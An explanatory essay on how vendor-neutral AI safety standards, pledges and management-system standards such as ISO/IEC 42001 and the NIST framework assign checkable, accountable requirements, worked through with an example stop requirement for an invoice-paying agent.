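# Vendor-neutral AI safety standards: specifying accountability without fixing a product or vendor

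## What a safety standard is and what it can be neutral about

A vendor-neutral AI safety standard is an agreed document that sets out what an AI system, or the organisation responsible for it, has to achieve, in terms that any supplier's product could satisfy. Engineers used such standards for buildings, aircraft, industrial control systems and computer security long before AI, and AI standards borrow most of their vocabulary. They suit AI because products and techniques change within months, so a rule tied to one of them soon becomes outdated. Their weakness is that they don't specify how to achieve the required result, so they depend on somebody being able to check it.

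A model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, and is free to take a series of steps towards a goal. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it to use. If a bank builds a customer-service agent on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer, though one firm can be both. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions.

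### Standards, laws, policies and pledges

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty meant to stop product rules from obstructing trade unnecessarily, defines a standard as a voluntary document, approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. It calls a mandatory document a technical regulation, even if the text is identical. The treaty doesn't cover services, so it is unclear how far it applies to AI that customers use over the internet, but the distinction between voluntary and mandatory documents is still relevant there.

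US federal policy defines more precisely what counts as a standard. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular No. A-119, Revised* (2016), which instructs federal agencies on the use of standards, counts definitions of terms, test methods and management practices as standards. It excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics, so an AI company's statement of values would not qualify.

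A company policy applies only to the firm that wrote it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, publish policies on when they will add safeguards or hold a model back. Each developer can generally change its own policy without the consent of rivals or customers.

A safety standard needs statements that somebody can check, and it has to be open to firms that were not present when it was agreed. A public pledge need not meet either condition. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the United States was thereby staying with self-regulation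 for the major developers. In December Britain followed with the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit conference organiser. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, and the aim is a "human-centred approach" to AI. A tester could not determine whether a given model had met that aim.

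A standard is voluntary until someone with power over a firm requires it. A customer can write it into a contract, which makes departing from it a breach. A government can do the same as a buyer, or it can cite the standard in a regulation, which can give legal force to a text that a private committee wrote. *Circular No. A-119* requires agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies in their purchasing and their rules, rather than standards the government writes for itself, unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

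One side effect is that the committee's publisher may hold copyright in what is now law, and the circular directs agencies to work with publishers to make such texts available. Another is that a regulation may keep citing an edition the committee has replaced, so agencies are to review the standards they cite every three to five years. That is a long interval for AI, given that ChatGPT had only just appeared four years before December 2026.

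Pledges can also become binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in September 2026 that the White House was considering whether to give its accord legal force.

Several kinds of organisation write standards that bear on AI:

- ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are formal international bodies whose members are national standards bodies.
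- CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and usually appear together as CEN-CENELEC.
- IEEE is a professional association of engineers that also publishes technical standards.
- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US government institute for measurement and standards.
- Industry consortia are groups of companies that agree on documents among themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment.

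### Requirements, and the people who check them

A requirement is a statement in a standard that anyone claiming conformity must meet. A recommendation is advice, so a firm can take another course and still claim conformity. The drafting rules of ISO and IEC reserve a different verb for each. A voluntary standard can contain requirements because nobody has to claim conformity, but anyone who does must meet all of them.

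ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary for this work, defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. The thing assessed may be a product, a process, a set of data, a person or an organisation. A certificate for a developer's organisation therefore doesn't cover its models.

The vocabulary sorts checks by how the checker is related to the thing being checked. A first-party check is done by the supplier, or by a designer, owner or investor. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a customer, a consumer group, a government purchasing office or a regulator that protects consumers. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest. A check by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the supplier's behalf and under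 its control.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that the six companies in the White House accord had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. (The December reports list SpaceX where the September ones had xAI.) An auditor can be external in the everyday sense but first-party in the ISO/IEC sense. Whether these auditors will be first-party depends on the terms of their engagement, above all on whether the company can direct their work.

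Checking takes several forms. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as putting 1,000 harmful requests to a model and counting refusals. Inspection is an examination that may rest on professional judgement. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and objectively evaluates how far the object meets the requirements, which ISO/IEC say must be defined before the audit begins. Under the accord, the auditors are due in December, but the companies' dates for control standards fall in January. An auditor who starts before the standards are ready will need some other document to audit against.

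In the same vocabulary, verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. "The model refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests in March" can be verified, but "The model is safe to release as a medical assistant" can only be validated. Much of what the public wants to know about AI safety is also about future use.

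After the check, a supplier's own statement of conformity is called a declaration, and a third party's is called a certification. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that a testing or certifying body is itself competent, impartial and consistent in its work. It is still unsettled whether anyone can accredit AI auditors yet. None of these statements is in itself a legal guarantee. The issuing body may repeat its checks, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw its statement if the object stops meeting the requirements. Surveillance may matter more than the first certificate for a model that its developer updates every few weeks.

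### Neutral about what?

People often use "vendor-neutral" loosely to praise standards that leave firms some freedom. That freedom comes in three separate kinds, and a standard can allow one but not another.

A requirement is neutral about the product or vendor if a firm can meet it with any supplier's goods, including its own. It is neutral about the technical method if it specifies a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. It is neutral about the checker if it leaves open whether the supplier, the customer or an independent body will judge conformity.

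The requirement "every agent must pass its output through a keyword filter, from any supplier" is neutral between vendors but fixes the method. Conversely, "the agent must disclose no customer records in a test that only Laboratory X may run" leaves the method open but gives one laboratory a monopoly on deciding which agents pass.

Official policy has favoured neutrality about method for decades, largely to protect trade, since a rule about construction can shut out a foreign product that works just as well. Under the code of good practice in the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, standards bodies should specify performance rather than design "wherever appropriate". *Circular No. A-119, Revised* sets the same preference for US agencies "where feasible and appropriate". Because of these qualifiers, the preference does not apply where nobody can state or measure the result, as is now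 the case for some AI risks.

A standard can also be neutral about who checks a product against it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2009), guidance for people who draft standards and regulations, advises them to put the requirements for a product in one document and the arrangements for checking it in another. The product document should not specify which party checks the product, what type of body does so, or which mark the product then carries. Those who rely on the standard make these choices later. The same requirements can therefore serve a regulator that accepts the supplier's declaration, another that insists on independent certification before a product enters the market, and a large buyer that prefers to run tests in its own laboratory.

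As its one exception, the guidance allows the product document to include sampling and test methods. This follows from a related principle that different parties assessing conformity with the same requirements should reach comparable results. If a supplier and a regulator get different results for the same model because each used its own prompts, the verdict depends on who ran the test. A standard that leaves design choices to firms therefore has to be strict about how anyone measures the product.

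### Four forms of requirement

Requirements differ in what they fix. Suppose that the aim is to stop a bank's customer-service agent from revealing other customers' records.

| Form | What it prescribes | Example | What the checker examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | How a thing is built | The agent has no connection to the full customer database | The system's configuration |
| Performance | A measurable result | The agent reveals no record in 1,000 scripted attempts to extract one | Test results |
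| Process | How the organisation plans, decides, records and reviews | A named manager approves every change to the agent's access rights | Records and interviews |
| Disclosure | What information the firm gives, and to whom | The bank publishes the results of its data-leak evaluations | The published document |

A design requirement, such as leaving out a database connection, can be neutral between vendors because any competent supplier can meet it, but it always fixes at least part of the method. It is also the easiest kind to check. A performance requirement leaves the method open, but it is only as good as its test. An agent that withstands 1,000 scripted attempts may still fail against one that is not in the script. One document often contains both kinds of requirement, as *Circular No. A-119* acknowledges. The circular tells agencies to choose the standard that allows the most flexibility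 in reaching the result.

Process requirements concern the firm more than the product, and they usually appear in management system standards. The directives that govern ISO and IEC's own work (ISO/IEC, 2021) define a management system as the connected elements through which an organisation sets policies and objectives and the processes to achieve them. These elements include structure, roles, responsibilities and planning. A management system standard can be neutral about nearly everything technical, so a firm can follow every procedure, keep every record and still release an unsafe agent.

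Disclosure requirements have a precedent in the labelling rules that the trade treaty's definition of a standard already includes. They require information but set no threshold. The bank in the example could publish a very poor result and still comply, and the pressure to do better would have to come from whoever reads it.

### Five questions about accountability

Accountability here means that a named party answers for a stated matter to someone able to judge it, on the basis of evidence and with consequences. We can test a standard against this definition by asking who answers, for what, to whom, on what evidence, and with what consequences.

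Each form of requirement covers different parts of accountability. A performance requirement usually defines the matter at stake precisely but may not specify which person or firm is accountable for it. That is a gap when a developer trains the model and a deployer gives it access to a database. A process requirement makes clear who is accountable but is often vague about the result. A disclosure requirement supplies evidence, sometimes to a public that lacks the expertise to judge it. The consequences mostly come from laws or contracts outside the standard, although a certifier can impose a sanction of a kind by withdrawing a certificate.

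These questions can be applied to the White House accord. Each signatory answers for itself, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each must also form an internal team by the end of the year to monitor the safety of its models. The signatories answer for model safety, which will remain loosely defined until the control standards specify what it means. They answer to an auditor they hire and to their own boards. The evidence will be whatever the auditor obtains, so the auditor's access to the models is decisive. Faisal reports that the accord carries no penalty for a company that misses the deadlines.

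## How a requirement is worded without naming a product

Committees at ISO and IEC follow the drafting rules in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2*, now in its ninth edition. Under these rules, the criteria in a requirement must be "objectively verifiable" (ISO/IEC, 2021). Company policies and diplomatic declarations don't have to follow the rules, but the rules are useful for assessing them too, because they show which kinds of wording someone who wasn't part of the negotiations could apply.

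The choice of verb matters most. In an ISO standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Drafters use "must" only for constraints that come from outside the document, such as a law of nature or a national statute. "The agent must be stoppable" would therefore describe an external constraint rather than set a requirement.

### Four wooden legs

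ISO and IEC prescribe performance requirements rather than design requirements "whenever possible", because performance requirements leave makers free to develop new techniques and are less likely to distort the market. They use a table as an example. "The table shall have four wooden legs" is a design requirement. The performance version requires the table to pass a test of stability and strength, and allows any number of legs in any material.

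The ISO/IEC example leaves the actual criteria blank, and filling them in is most of the drafter's work. The drafter has to specify how heavy the load is, where it rests, how long it stays there, and how far the top may sag. The standard won't cover anything the drafter forgets, so a table could hold the load and still tip over when a child leans on its edge. ISO/IEC tell committees to guard against such omissions. They also warn that specifying by performance can lead to "complicated, costly and lengthy testing procedures", whereas an inspector can count legs in seconds.

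The same trade-off applies to AI. A tester can confirm in minutes that an agent has no web browser, but may need thousands of trials to show that an agent with a browser doesn't leak customer data through it.

ISO and IEC product standards normally leave out manufacturing requirements, since a test on the finished item should be enough. ISO/IEC allow exceptions, and give the example of pressure vessels, whose manufacturing has to be inspected. A trained model arguably calls for the same treatment, because tests on the finished model sample only a small part of its possible behaviour and may miss a tendency caused by a flaw in the training data. A committee could reasonably invoke the exception to set requirements for training data.

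### Materials, trade names and patents

Sometimes a standards committee knows that a certain material is suitable but can't identify which of its measurable properties matter. The standard may then name the material, but ISO/IEC advise adding "or any other material or product proved to be equally suitable". This wording keeps the market open in principle, but the supplier of the named product still has an advantage, because rivals have no list of properties to meet and must instead show that their products perform as well in use.

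An AI standard would run into this problem if it required firms to screen an agent's output with a particular filter model or an equally suitable one. The drafters would also have to specify how to compare two filters, including which harmful outputs to test them on and how many false alarms to allow.

Brand names fall under stricter rules. Committees are to describe the product instead, writing "polytetrafluoroethylene" rather than "Teflon". If only one suitable product is on the market, ISO/IEC let the standard name it, with a footnote stating that this is not an endorsement and that users may choose an equivalent if they can show that it gives the same results. Committees may also name products as examples when their characteristics are hard to describe. The 2021 edition added public interest and public safety as grounds for naming a product. A security standard might, for instance, need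 to name a software component with a known vulnerability so that operators can replace it.

A company can also own a method that does not carry its name. A standard can include a patented method, but ISO/IEC require the introduction to disclose any patent rights identified during drafting. Under the policy that ISO and IEC share with the International Telecommunication Union, the patent holder declares whether it will license the patent free of charge, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or not at all. If the holder refuses, the standard cannot include the patented method. "Reasonable" has no fixed price, so a firm may have to pay a competitor to comply. In the foreword to their 2026 drafting guidance, ISO/IEC take no position on whether any claimed patent is valid and refer users to public databases for the latest claims.

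### Words that nobody can check

An ISO or IEC standard may contain only verifiable requirements. ISO and IEC bar phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and "of adequate strength" as subjective. They also forbid any requirement on a product's stability, reliability or lifetime if no known test can verify it in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee is no substitute, because it is a commercial promise, not a technical criterion.

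Much public wording on AI safety would fail this rule. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. A company that never allowed outside testing could say that testing had not been appropriate, and no record or experiment would prove it wrong.

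Qualifiers of this kind, such as "whenever possible" in ISO and IEC's own performance principle, can work if somebody has the authority to decide what was possible or appropriate. A dispute panel does this between governments at the World Trade Organization. Without such a judge, the drafter has to replace the qualifier with conditions. A checkable version of the Paris promise might read: "Before releasing a model to the public, the developer shall have the model tested by a body it does not control, using the method in Annex A, and shall publish the results within 30 days of the release." The 30-day limit is arbitrary, but anyone could tell whether a developer had met it.

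Company policy uses similar wording. In the introduction to the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI commits to implementing safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". "Sufficiently" is no easier to test here than in "sufficiently strong". An introduction can reasonably leave the criteria to later pages, but OpenAI labels its appendix on safeguards and tests of their efficacy "illustrative", so its contents are examples, not requirements.

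Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted a firmer promise from the same policy. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that "would meet a Critical standard". An outsider with access could observe the halt, but could not tell from this wording when it should end. OpenAI sets the "Critical" standard itself, and it is unclear whether "specified" safeguards must be working before development resumes.

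Strictly applied, the verifiability rule keeps out empty promises, but it also leaves out some of the risks that people worry about most. No short test can establish that an agent will make no unauthorised payment in five years of service, so an ISO committee could not require this, however much customers might want it. Drafters can fill part of the gap with narrower requirements that can be tested, such as a ceiling on each payment, and with requirements on how the firm monitors the agent in use.

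### Keeping the checker out of the requirement

ISO/IEC 17007 advises drafters to separate the requirements for a product from the arrangements for checking it. Standards committees, regulators, industry consortia and large buyers can all use it. The second edition, published in February 2026, distinguishes three kinds of content: requirements for the thing under assessment, methods for a single checking activity such as a test, and rules for a whole assessment scheme, including the organisations that do the checking.

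For an agent that makes payments, the time limit for stopping would be a requirement, and the procedure for timing the stop would be a test method. A rule requiring an independent laboratory to repeat the test every year would belong to the scheme. A regulator could then move from yearly to monthly tests without debating the time limit again.

ISO and IEC require their own committees to keep the same separation. Under their "neutrality principle", a supplier, a customer and an independent body must each be able to assess conformity with the document. A committee that wants additional rules on assessment must seek approval and put them in a separate document or part. It also may not make conformity depend on a quality management standard such as ISO 9001.

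In the first edition of the guidance, from 2009, ISO/IEC advised drafters to state an outcome with its limiting values and tolerances, and to give the method for determining it. It also advised them to divide requirements into sections that a regulator can cite separately, and to give the date of any other document that the text relies on. An undated reference covers every later change to that document, including changes the drafters never saw.

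The hardest advice to follow for AI is that any interested party should be able to carry out the test. Any customer with a clock and a test account can time how long an agent takes to stop, but only the developer and those it grants access can run a test that examines a model's internal workings.

### The same preference in law

Article 2.8 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* extends the preference for performance requirements over design requirements to governments' mandatory rules, again "wherever appropriate". Only a member government can bring a complaint, so a supplier shut out by a foreign design rule has to persuade its own government to bring one.

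The matching preference in *Circular No. A-119* is an instruction within the US executive branch, so its effect depends largely on how firmly the budget office presses agencies to follow it.

European procurement law regulates how requirements are worded. Under Article 42 of Directive 2014/24/EU, a public buyer may not normally refer to a make, source, patent, trade mark or particular process if this favours or eliminates certain firms or products. It may do so if the subject of the contract justifies it or, exceptionally, if no sufficiently precise description is possible. In the second case, it must add the words "or equivalent". It must also add them when it cites a standard, and a bidder can then prove by any appropriate means that its different solution meets the need equally well.

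In 1995 the European Court of Justice found against the Netherlands over a tender notice that specified the UNIX operating system without adding "or equivalent". In January 2025 it ruled on a Belgian network operator's request for stoneware and concrete sewer pipes, to which a maker of plastic pipes had objected. The court held that a buyer may insist on a material without adding "or equivalent" only if the need for that material follows inevitably from the subject of the contract.

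The pipe judgment applies neutrality to methods as well as brands. A city that asked for an AI agent "with a rule-based payment filter" could face the same objection from a supplier that controls payments in another way.

### A stop requirement for a payment agent

Suppose that a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices and wants to be able to stop it. "The agent must be easy to stop" would not survive an ISO editor. "Must" is the wrong verb and "easy" is subjective, while "stop" could refer to the agent's output, to the payments or to both. Here is one draft in each of the four forms:

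- Design: "The deployer shall route every payment through a gateway that holds the only bank credentials, and the gateway shall have a control that blocks all further payments."
- Performance: "After an authorised person gives a stop order, no payment instruction from the agent shall reach the bank more than 10 seconds later, in any trial of the test in Annex A."
- Process: "The deployer shall name a person with authority to stop the agent at any hour, shall rehearse a stop every three months, and shall record every rehearsal and every real stop order."
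- Disclosure: "The supplier shall give each customer the longest stopping time that it measured in the test in Annex A."

The 10 seconds are illustrative, and whether they are short enough depends on the agent. An agent that sends two payments a second, averaging €500 each, can pay out 2 × 10 × €500 = €10,000 after the order. One that makes one payment a minute will usually pay out nothing. A limit on the money that leaves after the order would treat both agents alike and address the harm the customer fears more directly.

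Annex A has to specify the rest of the test. The test needs a set number of trials, a simulated bank that records when each instruction arrives, a realistic number of open invoices, and stop orders at awkward moments, such as halfway through a batch.

Even with a good annex, the performance draft has two gaps. An agent that never pays anybody passes every trial, so the standard must also require the agent to do its ordinary work. The draft also covers only a working stop control, so a careful drafter would add that losing the connection to the control has the same effect as a stop order.

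The five questions about accountability bring out what each draft leaves open.

| Question | Design | Performance | Process | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The deployer | Whoever claims conformity | The deployer, which names a person to give the order | The supplier |
| For what? | A gateway with a blocking control | No payment after 10 seconds | Authority, rehearsals and records | An accurate figure |
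| To whom? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The customer |
| On what evidence? | The system's configuration | Timed trials | Staff rotas and records | The figure and the test behind it |
| With what consequences? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The design draft is the quickest to check, but the blocking control might take five minutes to work, and the wording rules out a firm whose bank can freeze the account just as fast. The performance draft states the result most precisely, but its grammatical subject is a payment instruction, so it makes no party responsible. If a trial fails, the developer, the deployer and the bank can each blame another. The process draft makes clear who has to act, but a deployer would still comply if every rehearsal took 40 minutes.

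The disclosure draft would help customers compare products, but it sets no limit. When a product is too complex for complete performance requirements to be practical, ISO/IEC accept a list of data from the supplier, provided that the standard specifies how the supplier measures the data. They do not accept such lists for health and safety requirements. Disclosure might therefore be enough for an agent that pays invoices, but not for one that controls an insulin pump.

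For the payment agent, the performance and process drafts work best together, because the time limit contains the damage and the duty rota ensures somebody is there to give the order.

The drafting rules explain most of the missing answers in the table. Because the standard has to suit any checker, it can't specify whom the firm answers to. ISO/IEC also forbid contractual and legal requirements in a standard, which rules out most consequences for failure. A contract can supply both: "The supplier shall deliver an agent that conforms to this standard. The customer may repeat the test in Annex A at any time, and may withhold fees if the agent fails."

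OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, gives a stopping time of 35 seconds for the company's own research systems. OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system that does the stopping, defines that time as running from "a decision to intervene" until the model's output halts. Output also stops if the stopping system itself goes down. The stopping time is far easier to test than "sufficiently minimize" because it has a number, a starting point and an end point.

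The figure has a narrower scope than the payment draft, though. It covers research workloads, not the agents that customers run. It also covers nothing after the model's output, and a payment already sent to the bank would still go through. To become a requirement in a standard, it would need a test that outsiders could repeat.

When the clock starts matters even more. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm. If staff used the full half hour and the halt then took the published 35 seconds, the process would run for 1,835 seconds after the alert, and the published figure would cover less than 2 per cent of that time. The imaginary payment agent, which spends €1,000 a second, would pay out €35,000 after the decision to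 stop it, but more than €1.8 million after the alert. A drafter who starts the clock at the decision needs another requirement for the time people take to decide.

### Neutral words that favour one supplier

Suppose three suppliers sell payment agents that take 1.8, 4 and 9 seconds to stop. A limit of 10 seconds admits all three, while a limit of 2 seconds gives one supplier the whole market without naming it. The tighter limit may be right if the agent sends instant payments that nobody can recall. If the bank releases payments once an hour and can cancel them until then, the tighter limit adds no protection. A reader can tell a safety threshold from a favour to one supplier by checking whether the drafters derived the number from the harm or from a product's data sheet.

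A threshold can be fair even if few firms can meet it. In 2002 the European Court of Justice considered a Helsinki bus tender that gave extra points for low emissions and noise. Few operators could earn the points, and one of them belonged to the city. The court held that this alone did not breach equal treatment. If it did, no buyer could ask for anything better than what most suppliers already sell.

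Test methods can also favour some suppliers over others. If Annex A takes the time of the stop order from a log format that only one supplier's software produces, the others have to rebuild their software before they can take the test. A requirement to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it acts would exclude products that write none, even if their makers could control them another way. And if a test is long and costly, as ISO and IEC warn it can be, it favours large suppliers, which can spread the cost over more customers.

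A supplier with influence over the drafting can get much the same advantage from a well-chosen threshold as from having its product named, and rivals may not notice until they fail the test. A committee can reduce this risk by publishing its reasons for the threshold and the test results for the products it considered. The footnote that ISO/IEC prescribe when only one product is suitable is fairer than an unexplained number, because it identifies whose product the committee had in mind and allows readers to use an equivalent.

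## Requirements that assign roles, records and reviews

A process requirement regulates an organisation without restricting its choice of technology. For the bank whose customer-service agent must not reveal other customers' records, one such requirement was that a named manager approve every change to the agent's access rights. The bank can follow that rule with a model from any developer, and can switch models without rewriting the rule.

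The rule creates accountability by leaving a record. If the agent leaks account details in June, the bank's files show the change that gave it access, which manager approved it, and the information she had at the time. Without those files, the engineers can say they acted on instructions, and the executives that nobody told them. The manager also knows her name will be on the approval, so she has a reason to read the request before she signs.

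### ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

ISO/IEC 42001 combines many such requirements into a management system for AI. ISO and IEC published the first edition in December 2023 for organisations of any size that develop, supply or use AI systems. An independent body can certify an organisation against it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The standard has the same outline as ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 14001 (environmental management), so a firm that already runs one of those systems can extend it to AI.

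The bank would start by defining the scope. It has to identify the laws, customers and other parties that matter to its use of AI, and its own role for each system, such as developer or user. It then states in writing what the scope covers. The scope may include the customer-service agent but exclude the model that scores loan applications, so anyone relying on the certificate should read the scope first.

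Top management then adopts an AI policy. The policy must commit the bank to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement, but the bank decides most of the rest. Top management also makes someone responsible for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard, and the same person or someone else responsible for reporting to top management on how well the system performs.

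The bank next does a risk assessment, for which it must write its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It identifies what could go wrong with the agent, estimates how likely each event is and how bad it would be, and compares the results with its criteria. A separate impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, including those of foreseeable misuse, and its results feed into the risk assessment. In the impact assessment, the bank has to consider cases such as an abusive former partner talking the agent into revealing a customer's new address, even if the bank itself would lose almost nothing.

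The bank then chooses its controls, the measures that reduce the risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them under nine objectives. They include a way for staff to report concerns, records of where training data came from, and logs of what a system did. The bank can design its own controls, but it has to compare its choice with the annex to check that it hasn't missed anything necessary. It then writes a "statement of applicability", in which it lists the controls it needs and justifies what it included and left out. For example, a bank that buys its model from a developer might exclude a control on acquiring training data because it doesn't train models.

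The controls contain no numbers. The one on testing requires the organisation to define its tests and the criteria for using them, so the bank could choose 1,000 scripted attempts to extract a record or only 50. Designated managers must then approve the bank's plan and accept the remaining risk. This step contributes more to accountability than any other in ISO/IEC 42001, because an identifiable person has agreed in writing to a stated risk.

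During operation, the bank repeats the risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, but it has to decide for itself which changes are significant. If the developer updates the underlying model every few weeks, a bank that treats those updates as routine could go a year without a new assessment.

The last steps check the system itself. In an internal audit, people who can be objective about the work check whether the bank follows the standard and its own rules. In a management review, top management looks at the audit results, past decisions and changes in the bank's circumstances, and decides what to improve. When anyone finds a nonconformity, a requirement that the bank has not met, the bank must deal with the consequences, look for the cause, fix it, and later check that the fix worked. The bank keeps records throughout, and an outside certifier relies heavily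 on them.

### One certificate, two levels of risk

Two invented firms, Alder and Birch, sell agents that pay invoices, and both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Each agent pays 200,000 invoices a year, averaging €500. Alder's risk criteria allow one wrong payment in 10,000, or 20 a year, worth €10,000. Birch's allow one in 500, or 400 a year, worth €200,000. Birch's managers reason that customers recover most mistaken payments and prefer a cheaper product. They have assessed, documented and accepted the effect on small suppliers who wait for their money.

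The standard gives an auditor no grounds to refuse Birch a certificate, as long as no law or contract sets a lower limit. The two certificates would look the same. A customer could find the difference in the risk criteria and test records, but the standard doesn't require either firm to publish them.

The safer firm can get the worse audit report. If Alder's agent makes 40 wrong payments in a year, Alder has exceeded its own limit and must investigate, and an auditor who finds no investigation will report a nonconformity. Birch has nothing to correct even if its agent makes 330, because that is within its own limit. This gives firms a reason to set themselves easy targets.

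The certificate still has some value to a customer, because both firms know how often their agents go wrong and each has a manager who is accountable for that rate. A third firm without such a system might not have measured its own rate.

### The NIST framework

The US counterpart is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. In July 2024 it added a companion document on generative AI, with more than 200 suggested actions for 12 risks. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST had also planned a formal review by 2028. A contract that cites the framework should therefore give the version.

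The framework groups its advice under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture. "Map" covers the setting where a system will work and the people it could affect. "Measure" covers tests and monitoring, and "Manage" covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds. The functions contain 72 short statements of desired outcomes, such as executives taking responsibility for decisions about AI risk, or staff knowing who can shut down a system that does not work as intended.

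Much of this overlaps with ISO/IEC 42001, but the NIST text is guidance. A firm can adopt ten of the 72 outcomes and truthfully say it uses the framework. The framework has no pass mark, so a firm cannot be certified against it. However, a consultant can review a firm against it, and a customer can make any of its statements a contractual duty. NIST also states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so Alder and Birch could both follow it fully.

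The framework advises organisations to document the risks they can't or won't measure. A frontier developer's list might be more informative than its test results, because the board could see from it which assurances rest on judgement alone.

### When it makes sense to regulate management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when governments should regulate how firms plan instead of what they build or achieve. The paper distinguishes three stages at which governments can intervene. A regulator can require firms to plan, prescribe the technology they use, or set a limit on the result.

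If a regulator can measure results at reasonable cost, it can set a performance requirement and let firms work out how to meet it. If it can't measure them, but the firms are much alike, it can find a technology that works and require every firm to install it. Management-based regulation suits the remaining case, in which results are hard to measure and firms differ too much for one technology to work for all of them. The firms know their own operations better than the regulator does, so the regulator requires them to use that knowledge.

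Food safety is one of the paper's main examples. An inspector can't test every fish fillet for bacteria, and a cannery has little in common with a smokehouse. In the 1990s US regulators therefore required seafood, meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit for each, monitor it and keep records.

AI appears to meet both conditions, since a bank, a hospital and a frontier developer face different hazards and many of the results are hard to measure. But the food plants could set limits with a known relation to the harm, because microbiologists knew what temperature kills salmonella. Nobody yet knows how many hours of testing, or what share of sessions under review, would make a dangerous act by a model acceptably unlikely.

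The theory also explains why this kind of regulation can produce little more than paperwork. A firm plans seriously when it expects to benefit, as a cannery does if poisoning its customers would ruin it. When the harm falls mainly on others, or the remedy would delay a profitable release, the firm has a reason to write the plan and not follow it. The regulator will have trouble noticing, since it chose this approach because it couldn't measure the results. Firms put their effort into the plan because the regulator can inspect it.

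Laws that require planning can nevertheless change what firms do. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants across US states, 14 of which had adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by more than the rest. Federal law also required the plants to report their releases, so the public could see which ones had not cut them.

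California has taken a similar approach to frontier AI. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the state's SB 53 law leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies powers to verify what developers report.

### What older management standards achieved

ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent for long-term studies of its effects, but researchers have studied ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 for decades. These studies are hard to interpret because firms choose whether to seek certification. If well-run firms are more likely to apply, certified firms will look better even if the standard has no effect.

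In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) matched Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, nearly 1,000 in total. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The commercial benefits were therefore clearer than the safety benefits, as one would expect from a standard that customers demand and that concerns consistent quality. Matching can't rule out hidden differences between the two groups, such as better managers.

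Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001, which is a closer parallel because pollution mostly harms outsiders. In two 2005 papers, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* and *Covenants with Weak Swords*, they examined more than 3,000 US industrial facilities, using statistical models to account for the facilities' choice to seek certification. Certified facilities complied better with the Clean Air Act and reduced their toxic emissions faster. The "weak swords" in the second title refer to the standard's enforcement, which relies on outside audits but doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

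The standard evidently had some effect despite weak enforcement. But these facilities were also subject to the Clean Air Act, with its government inspectors and fines, and certification helped them meet those existing obligations. The studies don't show that a management standard would work as well without such a law.

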